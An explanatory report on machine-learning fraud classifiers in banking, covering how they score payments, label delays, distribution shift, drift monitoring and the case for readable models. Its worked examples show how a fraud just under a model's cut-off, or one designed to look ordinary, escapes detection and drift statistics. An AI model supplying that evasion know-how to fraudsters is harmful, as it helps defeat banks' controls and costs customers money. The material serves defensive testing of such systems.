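# Probing Opaque Fraud Classifiers for Blind Spots and Brittleness under Distribution Shift

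## How a fraud classifier works and what it is never shown

A fraud classifier is a machine learning model that scores how likely a payment, or an application for an account or a loan, is to be fraudulent. Banks, card issuers and payment processors train these models on past transactions whose outcome they believe they know, and use the scores to decide which new transactions to stop or examine. Fraud is rare but expensive. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), put the total for the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments, up 17% from 2023.

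Most of these models are hard for people to interpret, and all learned from fraud that somebody had already caught. A fraud that differs only slightly from the known ones can therefore receive a low score, and the bank gets no sign that anything went wrong. Probing means submitting chosen inputs to a model to find where it fails. Following one payment through the system helps explain why these failures exist.

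### From payment to decision

Suppose a customer uses her bank's app late on a Tuesday evening to send €480 to an account she has never paid before. The raw record of this payment is short. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks on fraud classifiers using bank data whose main fields are the customer's identifier, the amount, the time, the recipient's account number and its country, the internet address and network of the connection, and a session number.

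The payment alone is weak evidence, because €480 at night is ordinary for one customer and strange for another. The bank therefore adds aggregated features, which are inputs that its software computes from the customer's past transactions. These include how many payments she made in the last day, the sum over seven days, the mean over thirty, and whether she has paid this recipient before. In this example, they might show three payments today, €1,150 this week against a usual €300, and a new recipient. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested such features on a dataset of more than 30 million card transactions. Adding thirteen of them raised a tree-based classifier's PR-AUC (explained below) from 0.163 to 0.219.

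Aggregation also limits what anyone can change. The customer, or a fraudster acting in her name, supplies only the raw record. Lowering the amount from €480 to €180 takes €300 off both the day's sum and the week's sum, and €100 off the mean of the day's three payments. Nobody can change one of these numbers without changing the others, and some combinations, such as a one-day sum larger than the seven-day sum, match no possible history. A feasible record obeys every rule of this kind and could exist in the real system. A mutable feature is an input that an attacker can change. Attackers cannot see some inputs at all. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the recent number of frauds at a particular payment terminal.

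The classifier turns the raw and aggregated features into a score between 0 and 1. Neural networks can do this, but ensembles of decision trees are a common choice. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, that ends in a leaf holding a value. The Fraud Detection Handbook, an open textbook, trained a tree with only two levels of tests on real card data in its chapter *Real-world data*. The main fraud pattern in that tree is a payment at a recently compromised terminal by a customer with more than 13 payments in the previous 24 hours. An analyst can read this rule and recognise a habit of card thieves, who tend to use a stolen card as often as they can.

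Boosted trees add many small trees together. Training starts from a constant F₀, measures the errors that the current sum makes on the training data, fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction η of it to the sum, and repeats. After M rounds the model is

F(x) = F₀ + η · [t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t_M(x)],  with score s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x))),

where x is the list of features and t_m(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree number m. The method suits payment data, which come as tables of amounts, counts and yes-or-no fields. Trees need no common scale for these, they pick up combinations (new recipient, late hour, unusual amount) that nobody has to specify in advance, and they score quickly. Random forests, a close relative, average trees that the algorithm trains separately. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, chose them partly because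 several earlier studies had found them the most accurate on card fraud.

Such a model is opaque even to bank staff who hold the file. They can print every test in every tree, but 500 trees of six levels have up to 32,000 leaves, and each payment's score is the sum of 500 leaf values, none of which determines it alone. According to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators can neither interpret the classifier nor edit it by hand; they can only have it retrained. Some evidence suggests that limited understanding is common in the industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 UK financial firms, found that 75% already used AI and that nearly half of those users only partially understood what they deployed, as Finextra reported in *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The survey covers AI of every kind, so it bears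 on fraud classifiers only indirectly.

Two other properties of tree ensembles matter for probing. First, the score moves in steps because each test compares a feature with a fixed cut-off. It can stay level while an amount rises by €50 and then jump at the next euro. Second, the ensemble returns a score for every input, even one unlike anything in the training data, which falls into whichever leaves cover it. The score does not indicate that the training data contained nothing similar.

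Suppose the €480 payment scores 0.71, and the bank blocks payments that score above 0.95 and sends the others above 0.60 to an analyst. An analyst reviews this one and phones the customer. Where a bank sets these thresholds depends a good deal on staffing. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model a day's alerts as the k payments with the highest scores, where k is the number that investigators can check. Some recent systems alert the cardholder directly when a score is very high, for example by text message, without involving an investigator. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* recommends using this practice with caution because it can damage the customer's trust.

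The classifier is one control among several. In the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card, and hand-written rules then block obvious fraud. The classifier and a separate set of hand-written scoring rules examine payments only after they are authorised. An alert therefore leads to a frozen card but cannot undo the first payment. Other systems also run a model while the payment is still in progress. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that this model has about a hundred milliseconds to run, which is usually only enough time for simple rules and models that use raw information. At this stage, operators prefer to let some fraud through rather than refuse genuine customers.

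### Measuring errors when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of payments a classifier sorts correctly, is a poor measure of a fraud classifier. In an invented example, 2,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. The classifier flags 80% of the frauds and, by mistake, 0.5% of the legitimate payments.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |

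Its accuracy is 99.46%. A system that approved every payment would reach 99.8% and catch nothing.

The bank cares about two other measures. Recall is the share of frauds that the classifier flags, 1,600 of 2,000 or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, 1,600 of 6,590 or 24%, so analysts see about three false alarms for every fraud. Both figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more fraud but usually produces more false alarms. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. It would be 1 for a classifier that ranked every fraud above every legitimate payment, and about 0.002, the share of fraud in this example, for one that ranked payments at random, so a classifier with a value such as 0.219 can be useful. The better-known area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud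 ranks above a randomly chosen legitimate payment. It tends to make a classifier look better than it is when fraud is rare, because it compares the 4,990 false alarms with the 998,000 legitimate payments rather than with the 1,600 frauds caught.

A fraud rate of 0.2% matches the online card purchases in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, and Carminati and colleagues give 0.1% to 1% as the usual range for banking datasets. But 0.2% is high for payments in general. The EBA and ECB report that, by number, about 0.015% of card payments and 0.002% to 0.003% of credit transfers were fraudulent in 2024. At the card rate, a million payments would include 150 frauds. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the classifier would catch 120 of them and still raise about 5,000 false alarms, so its precision would fall to a little over 2%.

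The imbalance also affects training, because an algorithm that minimises total errors can make very few by ignoring fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained each tree on all the frauds in the training set and a similar number of randomly chosen legitimate payments. Other methods give missed frauds more weight as errors, or create artificial frauds by interpolating between real ones. These artificial frauds lie between known ones, so they cannot represent a kind of fraud that nobody has recorded.

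### Where the labels come from

To train and test a classifier, the bank needs each past payment to be labeled fraudulent or legitimate. In a working system, these labels come from several sources with different delays and errors, whereas in many published experiments they are available the next day.

Analysts supply the quickest labels. When they phone a cardholder about an alert, they learn what the payment was, and they usually also check the card's other recent payments. But they reach only a small fraction of each day's transactions, which the classifier selects. Cardholders supply more labels when they dispute a payment, which can take weeks. On a real system, Nguyen and colleagues found that investigators had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most of the rest followed within a week to ten days. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe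 how the bank labels the remaining payments genuine by default once enough days have passed without a dispute, then adds them to the training set.

If the bank declines a payment automatically and nobody asks the customer about it, the bank never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls this endogenous censoring, meaning that labels are missing because of the model's own decision, and distinguishes it from delay. A delay unrelated to the model or the true label only makes a performance estimate out of date, but if the missing labels depend on either of them, the estimate is biased and waiting longer does not remove the bias.

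In the example above, suppose that customers report 300 of the 400 missed frauds and overlook the other 100, which the bank then records as legitimate payments. The bank now counts 1,900 frauds, of which it caught 1,600, and reports a recall of 84% when the true figure is 80%. When it retrains the classifier, it also uses those 100 frauds as examples of legitimate payments. If they share a pattern, the new model may score that pattern as safer than the old one did.

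A bank could reduce the bias by checking a random sample of payments, whatever their score. But random checks take up analysts' time, and nearly all of them would turn up honest customers. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect that investigators would ignore requests for random checks because they have to concentrate on the most suspicious cases. As a result, the training set amounts to a record of past attacks that somebody noticed.

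### Distribution shift

Write x for the features of a payment and y for the truth about it, 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. The training data follow a joint distribution P_train(x, y), and the payments that the classifier meets in use follow P_use(x, y). Distribution shift is any difference between the two. Since

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y),

one can sort shifts by the factor that changes.

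Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. In December, for example, people buy more and use different shops, but a purchase with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as it was in June. The shift would not harm a perfect classifier, but it may harm a real one, because a real one learned the relation between x and y only where it had data.

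In a base-rate shift, P(y) changes but frauds and legitimate payments each look the same as before. This could happen if thieves obtained a large batch of card numbers and committed twice as many frauds of a familiar kind. In the example, recall stays at 80% and precision rises from 24% to 39%, but every score is now too low for the actual risk.

Concept drift is a change over time in P(y | x), the probability of fraud given the inputs. A customer making and confirming a transfer on her own phone used to be fairly good evidence that the transfer was genuine, but it becomes weaker evidence when fraudsters persuade customers to send the money themselves. According to the EBA and ECB, such manipulation of the payer now accounts for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers.

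These types of shift are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. By Bayes' rule, a change in the base rate also alters P(y | x), and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues use "concept drift" for both changes in customers' habits and new frauds. They also show that some shift is present before anyone's behaviour changes. Analysts label the payments that the classifier scored as most suspicious, so a model trained only on those labels learns from a sample quite unlike the payments it will have to score.

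None of this notation shows who caused a change, which matters most for security. Holidays, price rises and new payment apps change customers' behaviour regardless of the classifier, but fraudsters adapt to it by keeping what gets through and dropping what does not. P_use therefore becomes partly a product of the model's own weaknesses, and the error rate on last year's fraud may be a poor forecast of this year's. The EBA (2025) reported a similar shift around another control, strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity to confirm a payment. It still works against the frauds regulators designed it to prevent, while manipulation of payers is growing.

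Fraudsters cannot adapt freely. Lunghi and colleagues point out that each trial uses up a stolen card or risks losing it, that an approved payment may still lead to a block once an investigator reviews it, and that a classifier is harder to study when the bank keeps updating it.

### Blind spots, evasion and access

If the classifier gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.55, the score is uncertain, and a modest change to the threshold would send the payment to an analyst. But nothing flags a fraudulent payment for review if it scores 0.02. A single high-confidence error like this is an unknown unknown, while a blind spot is a coherent region of inputs in which the model is confident and wrong.

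A classifier can give a fraud a low score without being wrong. A score of 0.02, read as a probability, means that two in every hundred such payments are fraudulent, and a thief who happens to shop exactly like the cardholder will be among them. The region around that payment is a blind spot only if fraud there is much more common than the score implies, and finding out requires examining neighbouring inputs. Overall test results will rarely reveal a blind spot, because a region that holds 20 of the 2,000 frauds in the example can lower recall by at most one percentage point. Two models with the same test results can also behave quite differently in that region, a problem that researchers call underspecification.

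Evasion means deliberately exploiting such errors by changing a fraudulent input so that the model scores it as legitimate. The evasion rate is the share of attempted frauds that the classifier lets through. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes evasion, which occurs once the model is in use, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training. Lunghi and colleagues consider poisoning the lesser threat to payment systems because outsiders normally cannot reach the training data and would have to inject an enormous number of transactions to make a difference.

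What an attacker or tester can do depends on what they know about the model. Someone with white-box access knows everything about it, including its parameters and training data. Someone with black-box access can see its outputs but neither its parameters nor its training data. Grey-box access covers the cases in between. NIST notes that knowledge of how a system computes its features is an important assumption in finance, where much of the processing happens before the data reach the model. Carminati and colleagues defined these levels of knowledge for a bank and added the victim's payment history, which is needed to estimate the aggregated features.

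| Level in Carminati and colleagues | Training data | How features are computed | Algorithm and parameters | Customer's past payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | all |
| Grey-box | unknown | known | unknown | one month |
| Black-box with data | known | unknown | unknown | all |
| Black-box | unknown, but holds another dataset | unknown | unknown | one month |

Researchers don't all use these names the same way. An attacker who holds the bank's own training data would count as grey-box under NIST's definitions. In the three lower rows, the attacker can train a surrogate model that behaves roughly like the target and test payments on it first. A bank's own testers can have white-box access, which NIST regards as a way to study the worst case. A fraudster outside the bank generally doesn't see the score, only whether a payment went through and, perhaps days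 later, whether the card still works.

There are four main views on what a bank should do about errors that its own records do not show. One is that fraud will keep changing whatever the bank does, so the bank should monitor the classifier closely and retrain it as labels arrive. Advocates of readable models would replace the opaque model with one whose rules people can inspect, expecting this to reveal gaps. Others would search for failures by algorithm, generating many altered payments and recording which ones pass. A fourth group would pay people to find errors the classifier makes with confidence, because people can think of frauds that no dataset contains. These groups disagree mainly about whether real fraudsters could carry out the attacks that succeed in a laboratory, whether failures found in a copy of the model also exist in the live system, and whether repairing the gaps that testers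 find makes the classifier safer or mostly moves the errors elsewhere.

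## The view that fraud changes and models must be monitored and retrained

People who run fraud systems worry first about outdated models because a classifier trained in March still applies March's patterns in September, when customers and fraudsters have changed their behavior. On this view, most missed frauds come from an out-of-date model, so a bank should detect change quickly and retrain on fresh labels. Retraining is attractive because it uses frauds that have already happened, so nobody has to guess what the next fraud will look like. It also relies on labels the bank already collects, and it works for both opaque and readable models.

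Dal Pozzolo and colleagues divide methods for adapting to changes in fraud into two families. In active adaptation, the bank runs a statistical test on incoming data or on the classifier's errors and retrains when the test detects a change, which suits abrupt changes. In passive adaptation, the bank retrains continually, often on a sliding window that drops the oldest data, which suits gradual changes.

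### What fresh labels gain

The same researchers tested the passive approach on more than 75 million online card payments made by European customers from late 2013 to early 2014 and from August 2014 to May 2015. They began by observing that a bank's two main kinds of label describe different populations. Analysts' recent feedback contains a lot of fraud, while the delayed labels are overwhelmingly for genuine payments and may be obsolete by the time they arrive. If a bank pools the two, the delayed labels dominate the feedback.

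They therefore trained one random forest on each kind and averaged the results:

P(fraud | x) = α · P_feedback(fraud | x) + (1 − α) · P_delayed(fraud | x), with α = 0.5.

The feedback forest used 15 days of analysts' labels, while the delayed forest used eight days of payments, all at least a week old. On each simulated day, analysts checked 100 cards, and the researchers counted how many had been used fraudulently. For comparison, they added an ideal forest that immediately received the correct label for every payment from the past week, which no bank could do.

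| Training labels | Defrauded cards per 100 checked, 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed only | 21 | 25 |
| Feedback and delayed, pooled | 22 | 25 |
| Feedback only | 32 | 32 |
| Two forests, averaged | 35 | 37 |
| Every recent label (ideal) | 25 | 30 |

Learning separately found 12 or 13 more defrauded cards per hundred checks than pooling did. It even beat the ideal forest, probably because feedback concentrates on the suspicious cases from which the day's 100 alerts are drawn. The ideal forest was better at ranking payments as a whole. Results varied widely from day to day with the number of defrauded cards, but the differences remained when the researchers compared the classifiers' daily ranks.

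The table also contains evidence of drift. The ideal forest differs from the delayed forest mainly in having labels that are a week fresher, and its card precision was higher by four or five cards per hundred. In another experiment, the researchers joined pairs of non-consecutive months to create abrupt changes. Card precision fell by 12.5% for the delayed forest and by 7.7% for the averaged pair of classifiers.

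Another result fits the view less well. In a run where delayed labels took 15 days to arrive, a forest trained once and never updated still found 20 defrauded cards per hundred in the earlier data and 23 in the later. Retraining it daily on delayed labels raised this only to 24 in both, while the averaged pair reached 38. This may be because much card fraud comes in campaigns lasting days, which would make two-week-old labels nearly as stale as labels from months before. Most of the gain came from analysts' recent labels, which analysts produce only for payments that the classifier has already scored highly.

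### When a criminal market closes

Retraining did much worse after a sudden change in bitcoin data. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released 203,769 transactions from Elliptic, a cryptocurrency analysis company, in 49 snapshots about two weeks apart. Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit because they came from sources such as scams, ransomware and Ponzi schemes, and 42,019 as licit; the rest have no label. The researchers trained on the first 34 snapshots and tested on the last 15. They reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

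| Model, using all features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.404 | 0.593 | 0.481 |
| Simple neural network | 0.694 | 0.617 | 0.653 |
| Graph neural network (best basic version) | 0.812 | 0.623 | 0.705 |
| Random forest | 0.956 | 0.670 | 0.788 |

(A graph neural network combines each transaction's features with those of the transactions linked to it.)

These averages don't show that every model performed poorly from snapshot 43 onward, when a dark market, an online market for illegal goods, suddenly closed. Weber and colleagues also retrained the random forest after every test snapshot, assuming that it received the correct labels each time, but it still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions. This counts against the view that retraining is the remedy, especially since a bank's labels are never that prompt or complete.

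Maganti (2026) reports in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* that the illicit share of transactions dropped from 11.6% in the training period to 0.3% after snapshot 42. Snapshot 46 had three illicit transactions out of 960. Maganti's random forest scored an F1 of 0.821 over the whole test period, although its performance again collapsed almost completely at the end. The small counts probably explain part of the failure, because a model can learn little from three examples and an F1 computed on three cases is largely due to chance.

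Maganti calls this a base-rate shift: illicit transactions became rarer but looked much the same. As evidence, the paper reports that the statistical distance between each test snapshot's inputs and the training data stayed nearly flat, between 0.20 and 0.31. But Maganti also describes a collapse in which recall falls while precision holds up. A drop in the base rate alone would lower precision and leave recall unchanged, so if recall fell, the remaining illicit transactions must have differed in kind from the earlier ones. A distance computed over all transactions could easily fail to show that difference when 997 in every 1,000 are licit.

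The Elliptic figures need some caution. In *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026) worked out what most of the undocumented features mean and found that many describe a bitcoin address as it stood when Elliptic built the dataset, including money it received after the transaction in question. Such leaks usually inflate test scores, so they are unlikely to have caused the collapse. The labels also mark criminal senders rather than defrauded customers, so the data illustrate how a model can fail better than they indicate how much a bank would lose.

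*Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (2026) describes a detector by Buu and Kim for groups of linked cryptocurrency transactions, 97% of which shared a participant with the training data. Its average precision, a measure close to PR-AUC, was 0.966 under ordinary cross-validation but 0.673 when no participant appeared in both training and test data. Part of its performance therefore seems to have come from recognising known parties. For a model like this, the distribution shifts when new criminals replace old ones, even if they use the same methods.

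### A stress test with new accounts

Milder changes can do much less damage. In *ChequeMark*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied cheques that businesses deposit at a bank after hours. The bank releases the money the next business day, but a domestic cheque can take up to five business days to clear, and the bank cannot recover money already withdrawn against a bad one. The researchers, who work at Royal Bank of Canada, simulated a year of data on 17,093 business clients. They combined boosted trees trained on known fraud, an anomaly detector that needs no labels, and a graph neural network.

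The original test set had 3,418 clients, 88 of them fraudulent, and the system flagged the riskiest 3%. A shifted test set increased the share of clients with accounts less than 18 months old from 5.6% to 20.7% but kept the overall share of fraud the same. Fraudsters often exploit new accounts, and a bank knows little about the owners of such accounts.

| Frauds caught, of 88 | Ordinary test set | Shifted test set |
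|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees alone | 83 | 79 |
| Three models combined | 83 | 80 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the combined system is more robust to shift, but its advantage is one client, which could easily be luck. The more useful result is that each system missed only three or four more frauds when the share of new accounts nearly quadrupled.

But this was a change in the mix of clients, and the simulated frauds still followed the rules that had generated the training data. The researchers acknowledge that tree models may have learned those rules, so their figures are upper bounds. They also split clients at random, so the training data could include frauds that happened after those in the test data. The experiment varied only one feature and provides little evidence about new methods of fraud.

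### How a bank detects drift

Labels arrive late, so a bank that waits for its measured recall to fall will be slow to act. Most monitoring therefore compares the current distribution of inputs or scores with an earlier one, because this needs no labels. The bank chooses a reference period in which it believes the classifier worked well and keeps those data fixed. It then compares each new day or week of data with the reference, checking each feature separately, as well as the classifier's scores.

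A common measure for this is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the values of a feature into bins, for instance payments under €20, €20 to €60, €60 to €200, and above. If eᵢ is the share of payments in bin i during the reference period and aᵢ is the share now, then

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

Every term is zero or positive, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. By convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable.

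Two-sample tests avoid the choice of bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic takes the cumulative distribution of the recent values, F_recent, and that of the reference values, F_ref, and finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = maxₓ |F_recent(x) − F_ref(x)|.

It handles one feature at a time and can miss a change in how features combine. Maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that Maganti used, covers many features together. It defines a similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) between any two records, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones, where σ sets the scale. Then

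MMD² = average k within the recent data + average k within the reference data − 2 · average k between them.

If both sets come from the same distribution, records are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is about zero.

Setting the alarm level is the hard part of monitoring. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested score monitoring on a different kind of classifier, which screens requests to language models for harm. The monitor compared a sliding window of recent scores with a fixed reference, and Leong set its alarm level by running it on 50 streams that contained no shift. It detected 86.8% of the artificial shifts. With a window of 100 scores, it detected them on average about 40 inputs after they began. Those shifts were drastic, mostly harmful requests replacing harmless ones. On a realistic mixture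 of harmless traffic, the false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor. Paydays, weekends and sales are likely to cause similar false alarms at a bank.

An alarm usually starts an investigation before any retraining. Xu and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the 30-day average PR-AUC falls more than 5% below its baseline, or when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on an important feature gives a p-value below 0.01. Once staff approved retraining, the system would train a new model on the last 12 months of labels and test it on held-out data. They have not yet deployed this part. A bank that ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 100 features every day at that threshold would get about one false alarm a day even if nothing had changed.

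Monitoring inputs and scores also cannot detect pure concept drift, where P(fraud | x) changes but P(x) stays the same, however well the monitoring is calibrated. Detecting it requires labels, because a score depends only on the payment's features, and if the distribution of features stays the same, so does the distribution of scores.

### How little a targeted attack moves the statistics

The main objection to this view concerns attacks on a small region of the inputs. Suppose a bank sorts a million payments into four equal bins of 250,000. The next month brings the same million payments plus 200 frauds, which the fraudsters designed to resemble ordinary payments in one bin. The share of that bin rises from 0.25 to 0.25015, and each of the others falls to 0.24995. So

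PSI = 0.00015 · ln(0.25015 / 0.25) + 3 · (−0.00005) · ln(0.24995 / 0.25) ≈ 0.0000001.

This is about a millionth of the usual alarm level of 0.1. The fraudsters would have to add about 240,000 payments to the bin to reach that level. Lowering the alarm level would not help, because two random samples of a million payments from the same population differ by about 0.000006 on average, roughly fifty times the effect of the attack. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does no better, because the 200 payments can move D by at most 0.0002, and with two samples of a million the gap must be about 0.0023 for the test to reject at the 1% level.

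But the attack causes the bank a serious loss. In the earlier example, the model missed 400 of 2,000 frauds in a million payments. The attack adds 200 missed frauds, which cuts recall from 80% to 73% and, at €480 each, costs €96,000. None of the bank's dashboards would show a problem until customers complained.

Monitoring smaller groups helps somewhat. If the 200 payments all went to new recipients in a country that normally receives 50 such payments a month, the count for that group would jump. But the bank has to pick the right group beforehand. Ten features with five bands each make nearly ten million combinations, which is more than the number of payments in the month, so most counts would be zero or fluctuate widely.

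### Training data that an attacker can influence

Retraining also gives outsiders some influence over the model. Frauds that draw no complaint enter the next training set as genuine payments, so an attacker could in principle use them to poison the model. Lunghi and colleagues argue that this would take too many transactions. Their argument is convincing for the classifier's overall behaviour, but less so for a region of the input space with few examples, where a few wrong labels can make up a large share of the data. Checking labels before training reduces the risk, as does testing each new model on confirmed older frauds before it replaces the current one.

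### Faster labels, anomaly detection and random review

One answer to these objections from supporters of monitoring is to hire more analysts so that labels arrive faster. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' 2013–14 data, raising the number of cards checked each day from 100 to 300 increased the averaged pair's result from 40% to 48% of the most that analysts could have found. The extra checks go to the next-highest scores, though, so they would help with a payment scored just under the threshold but not one scored 0.02. Prompt customer reports can identify low-scoring fraud, because customers don't need an alert to notice missing money. These reports work less well when a fraudster has persuaded the customer that the payment is legitimate.

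Anomaly detection does not depend on labels at all. The detector in ChequeMark is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each record stands alone. An unusual record separates after few splits. If E[h(x)] is the average number of splits needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the average expected for a dataset of n records, the anomaly score is

2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)),

which approaches 1 for the strangest records. On its own, the detector caught 14 of the 88 frauds in the ordinary test set and 21 in the shifted one. So it did improve as conditions moved away from the training data, as its advocates would expect. But about 80 of the roughly 100 clients that it flagged in the shifted set were honest. It is also poorly suited to the attack in the example above, where the fraudsters made their payments look ordinary.

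The remaining answer is to review approved payments at random, which would also give an unbiased estimate of how much fraud gets through. Another experiment by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues shows why random selection matters. They tried to correct the bias in analysts' feedback by giving more weight to the kinds of payment that analysts rarely see, but the feedback forest then found 25 or 26 defrauded cards per hundred checks instead of 32. The classifier selects the payments that look most like fraud, so the correction gave the least weight to the most informative examples. The same correction worked when they drew the training payments at random from those above €500.

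Checking payments at random takes a lot of analyst time. If a million payments include 200 fraudulent ones that evade the model, an analyst would find one in every 5,000 reviews on average. The bank would need about 15,000 reviews for a 95% chance of finding one, which is 150 days of work for a team that checks 100 payments a day, and one fraud would not reveal a pattern. The bank can improve the odds by sampling some kinds of payment more heavily and correcting for that afterwards, but it needs a reason to suspect those kinds.

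## The view that a readable model would reveal its own gaps

Advocates of readable models think a bank can learn which kinds of approved payment to suspect by reading the classifier itself. If staff could read the rules that let a payment through, they might notice a rule that a thief could easily get around before any customer lost money. These advocates would therefore replace the opaque model with one simple enough to inspect.

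### Why the training data leave gaps

A fraud classifier learns to separate the frauds that a bank has caught from the payments the bank believes are genuine. The usual test uses other payments from the same period. Many different models can pass this test equally well and still disagree about payments unlike any in the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many such models. The bank may then get one model rather than another because of something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

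To show this, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in those random numbers. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Average accuracy fell to 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, which shows that pixelation is hard for this kind of model. The standard deviation also rose to 2.4 points. This wider spread shows underspecification, because copies that performed almost identically on ordinary images differed on pixelated ones, and their ordinary accuracy gave almost no clue to which would do better.

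Another of their experiments is closer to fraud detection because it used records of events over time to predict a fairly rare outcome. They trained 15 neural networks on hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The networks had nearly the same PR-AUC, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale adjusted for how common the injury is. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that doctors do not need for the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the differences between the networks' scores grew. All the networks had learned partly from hospital routine, in which staff take most blood samples in the morning and extra ones from patients who worry them, but some relied on it much more than others.

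This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not always elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues also cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink did help on the training data, so removing it would have lowered the test score. In the kidney experiment, by contrast, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. Being able to read the model is most useful in cases like this, where anyone who knows about the shortcut can forbid it without lowering the test score.

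### A €500 limit in three trees

In an invented example, every fraud a bank has caught was for more than €500. The bank trains a boosted ensemble of only three trees. The ensemble's starting constant is −6.2, which corresponds to a fraud rate of 0.2%. The table gives the value of every leaf, and the last two columns show two payments, both to a new recipient at 23:00.

| Tree | Leaves | Payment of €501 | Payment of €499 |
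|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to €500: −1.0. Over €500, known recipient: +0.5. Over €500, new recipient: +3.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | Known recipient: −0.8. New recipient, up to €500: −0.5. New recipient, over €500: +2.5 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Before 22:00: −0.2. After 22:00, up to €500: −0.4. After 22:00, over €500: +2.0 | +2.0 | −0.4 |

The sums and scores are

F(€501) = −6.2 + 3.0 + 2.5 + 2.0 = 1.3, so s = 0.79,

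F(€499) = −6.2 − 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −8.1, so s = 0.0003.

If the bank reviews payments that score above 0.60, an analyst sees the first payment. The second, only €2 smaller, scores well below the average risk of 0.002.

Whether that low score was already a mistake when the bank trained the model depends on the legitimate payments in the training data. If thousands of customers had sent smaller sums to new recipients late at night, the low score was justified until thieves changed the amount. But if customers rarely made such payments, the data gave the low score little support. A model that used only the recipient and the hour would have done almost as well on that data and given both payments the same score.

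Someone reading these nine leaves would see the same cut-off in every tree and probably ask why a thief shouldn't send €499. Nobody can read a real ensemble of hundreds of trees this way. One tree might split the amount at €497 and another at €512, while a third uses the week's total, which tends to be high when a payment is large. The drop near €500 is then the sum of hundreds of small steps in different places, and no single tree contains it. Staff could find the drop by varying the amount of one payment and plotting its score. But they would first have to pick a suitable payment, and the curve could look quite different at another hour or for another recipient.

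### Rudin's case against opaque models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for readable models. Rudin considers a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that people can use it or so that it conforms to what they know about the domain. She disputes the common belief that such constraints reduce accuracy. On tabular data with meaningful features, she argues, simple and complex models often perform about equally well, and understanding the results helps people find errors in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

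Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate. She suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid opaque models wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

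Short rule lists need some adjustment before they suit fraud. An algorithm can find them by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ · number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule must remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth including. But when only 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, no rule could ever qualify unless the bank gave missed frauds much more weight. Even then, a preference for few rules works against rare patterns, since a rule that catches 20 frauds out of 2,000 is among the first to go.

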